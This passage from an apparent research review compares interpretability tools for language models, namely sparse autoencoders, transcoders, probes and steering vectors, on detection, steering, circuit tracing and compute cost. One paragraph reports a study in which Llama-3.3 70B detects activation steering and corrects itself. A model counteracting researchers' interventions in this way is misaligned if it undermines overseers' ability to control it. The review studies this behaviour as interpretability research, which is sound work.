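| Direction trained for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

All four kinds of direction did better at the earlier layer. Each layer's concepts came from its own dictionary, but prompting, which doesn't depend on a layer, scored about the same on both lists, so harder concepts at the later layer probably don't explain the gap. A vector added earlier may work better because the model has more layers left to adapt its answer to it. With only two layers tested per model, we can't tell where steering works best.

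In the same study, the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. In Gemma 2 9B, it detected concepts slightly better at layer 31 but steered slightly better at layer 20. The layer or direction that detects a concept best may therefore not be good for steering. Henry's pilot is consistent with this, since intervening at the layer of greatest separation had no special effect.

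#### Steering at every layer

Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer, using the direction they found for the concept at that layer:

h′_l = h_l + ε·c_l

Here c_l is the unit-length direction at layer l, and ε sets the strength. Adding a direction at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes very little compute, about 0.3 million operations per token. The bigger concern is that the changes add up in the residual stream. If the directions were the same at every layer and the model didn't counteract them, the total change would be 42 times as large as at one layer. If they were all perpendicular, it would be about 6.5 times as large. So ε has to be tuned separately for each choice of layers.

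The method could make a model answer in another language or rewrite Python code in JavaScript. The researchers ran 15 of the programs that a language model had given top marks, and 14 worked. In some tests, they tried leaving out the last five layers and chose whichever version worked better. They didn't compare those versions with steering at only a few well-chosen layers, so the results don't show that steering needs all those layers.

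Their results also conflict with *AxBench* on which directions steer well. For translating code, directions from regression worked better than differences of means, whereas in *AxBench* linear probes did worse. The studies differ in both task and number of layers, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

#### Choosing better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions. They matched latents to topic tags on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these latents came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, but prompting was still better. The method worked at both layer 17 and layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, although they had developed it only on layer 32.

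These results show only that some latents steer well, because Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best matches from a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Prompting also scored higher with their labels, which suggests that the topics were simpler. But simpler topics can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating almost closed.

They steer by fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value α. They first calculate the dictionary's reconstruction error, then change the latent, and finally add the error back. Everything except the change to that latent cancels out, leaving

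h′ = h + (α − f)·d

where f is the latent's original activation and d is its direction. With JumpReLU, steering with one latent therefore requires only that latent's own weights, however wide the dictionary is.

### Tracing a computation

Tracing requires knowing how the model gets from one layer to the next, while detection and steering can succeed without that knowledge. For example, a model completing the sentence "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the" might work out that Kyoto is in Japan and then recall Japan's currency, or it might have memorised a direct link between Kyoto and the yen.

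A researcher with dictionaries only at layers 5 and 25 could delete the Kyoto latent at layer 5 and see the yen latent at layer 25 weaken, but this would happen in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs to see whether a latent for Japan appears between those layers, and usually doesn't know in advance which layer to look at.

Transcoders at every layer make these steps visible. If we hold the model's attention patterns and rescaling steps fixed, an earlier latent i contributes

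f_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the input of a later latent j through the residual stream. Here f_i is the earlier latent's activation, d_i is the direction it writes and e_j is the direction the later latent reads. Suppose the yen latent receives a total input of 10, with 4 from known latents and 6 from MLPs that have no transcoder. The researcher can measure the 6 but can't say which concepts produced it, or easily follow it further back.

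The more layers a computation uses, the more likely it is that a missing transcoder will leave part of it unexplained. If a computation uses four different MLPs, chosen at random from 42, and the researcher has transcoders for half the layers, the chance of covering all four is about 5%. With transcoders for 38 of the 42 layers, the chance is still only 66%. Real computations don't use layers at random, but the example shows why a sample of layers is a poor substitute for all of them. Even transcoders for every layer leave some gaps, because they don't reconstruct the MLPs perfectly and don't explain attention patterns.

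In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.3 70B sometimes detects that steering has pushed it off topic and corrects itself. They identified latents involved in the detection, but had an SAE for only one layer. They say that analyzing several layers could show how the signal spreads through the network and triggers the correction.

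Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests residual-stream SAEs at a subset of layers for steering or for finding latents linked to a behaviour, and transcoders at every layer for tracing. It warns that wide transcoders at every layer can take a very large amount of compute. Encoding one token at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 175 billion operations with 262,144 latents per layer, over three times as many as the model itself uses. With 16,384 latents per layer, it would take about 11 billion, or a fifth of the model's compute (arithmetic).

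Researchers usually trace short prompts, so the compute needed to run the dictionaries matters less than it does for monitoring. Encoding 100 tokens at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes about 4 trillion operations, which a modern chip can do in under a second. Building the graph of connections takes more compute, and training the dictionaries takes more still.

### Are full suites worth their cost?

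Google DeepMind has lowered the priority of basic research on tools like SAEs, yet it released dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The announcement links to the reasons for the lower priority but doesn't repeat them. Those reasons probably include results like those of Kantamneni and colleagues, since Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was that study's senior author.

The study argues that if SAEs help us understand models, they should improve results on a practical task that is hard to fake. They mostly don't improve detection of known concepts, and plain probes take far less compute. For steering, prompting works better than either. Wu and colleagues add that a direction for a new concept is easy to train without retraining the rest, whereas a dictionary contains only the concepts it happened to learn in training.

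Supporters of dictionaries point out that a probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent for ungrammatical text kept firing on sentences labelled grammatical. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority judgment disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. But they later found that logistic regression could also have revealed the problem, so the dictionary was convenient but not necessary.

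Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs as research tools. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products. But if changing a latent produces the expected topic, that is evidence that its label is right and doesn't just reflect a quirk of the dataset used to find it. This supports having a dictionary at the layer under study, but it doesn't show that a team needs one at every layer.

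The negative results don't settle whether full suites are useful either, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection at one layer, not tracing. They cite a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues that used circuits of SAE latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues call such results promising, but say that each covers a single example and that some have weak comparisons. Better evidence would be a series of practical problems that researchers solved by tracing and couldn't solve with probes or by examining the training data.

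Google DeepMind says it hopes the suite will still be useful to other researchers. Anyone who studies a Gemma 3 model can use the suite without paying to train it, so even occasional uses may justify the cost. A company with an unreleased model has to pay for all the training itself, so it could start with probes at every layer and wide SAEs at about four layers, and train transcoders for all layers only when it has a computation to trace.
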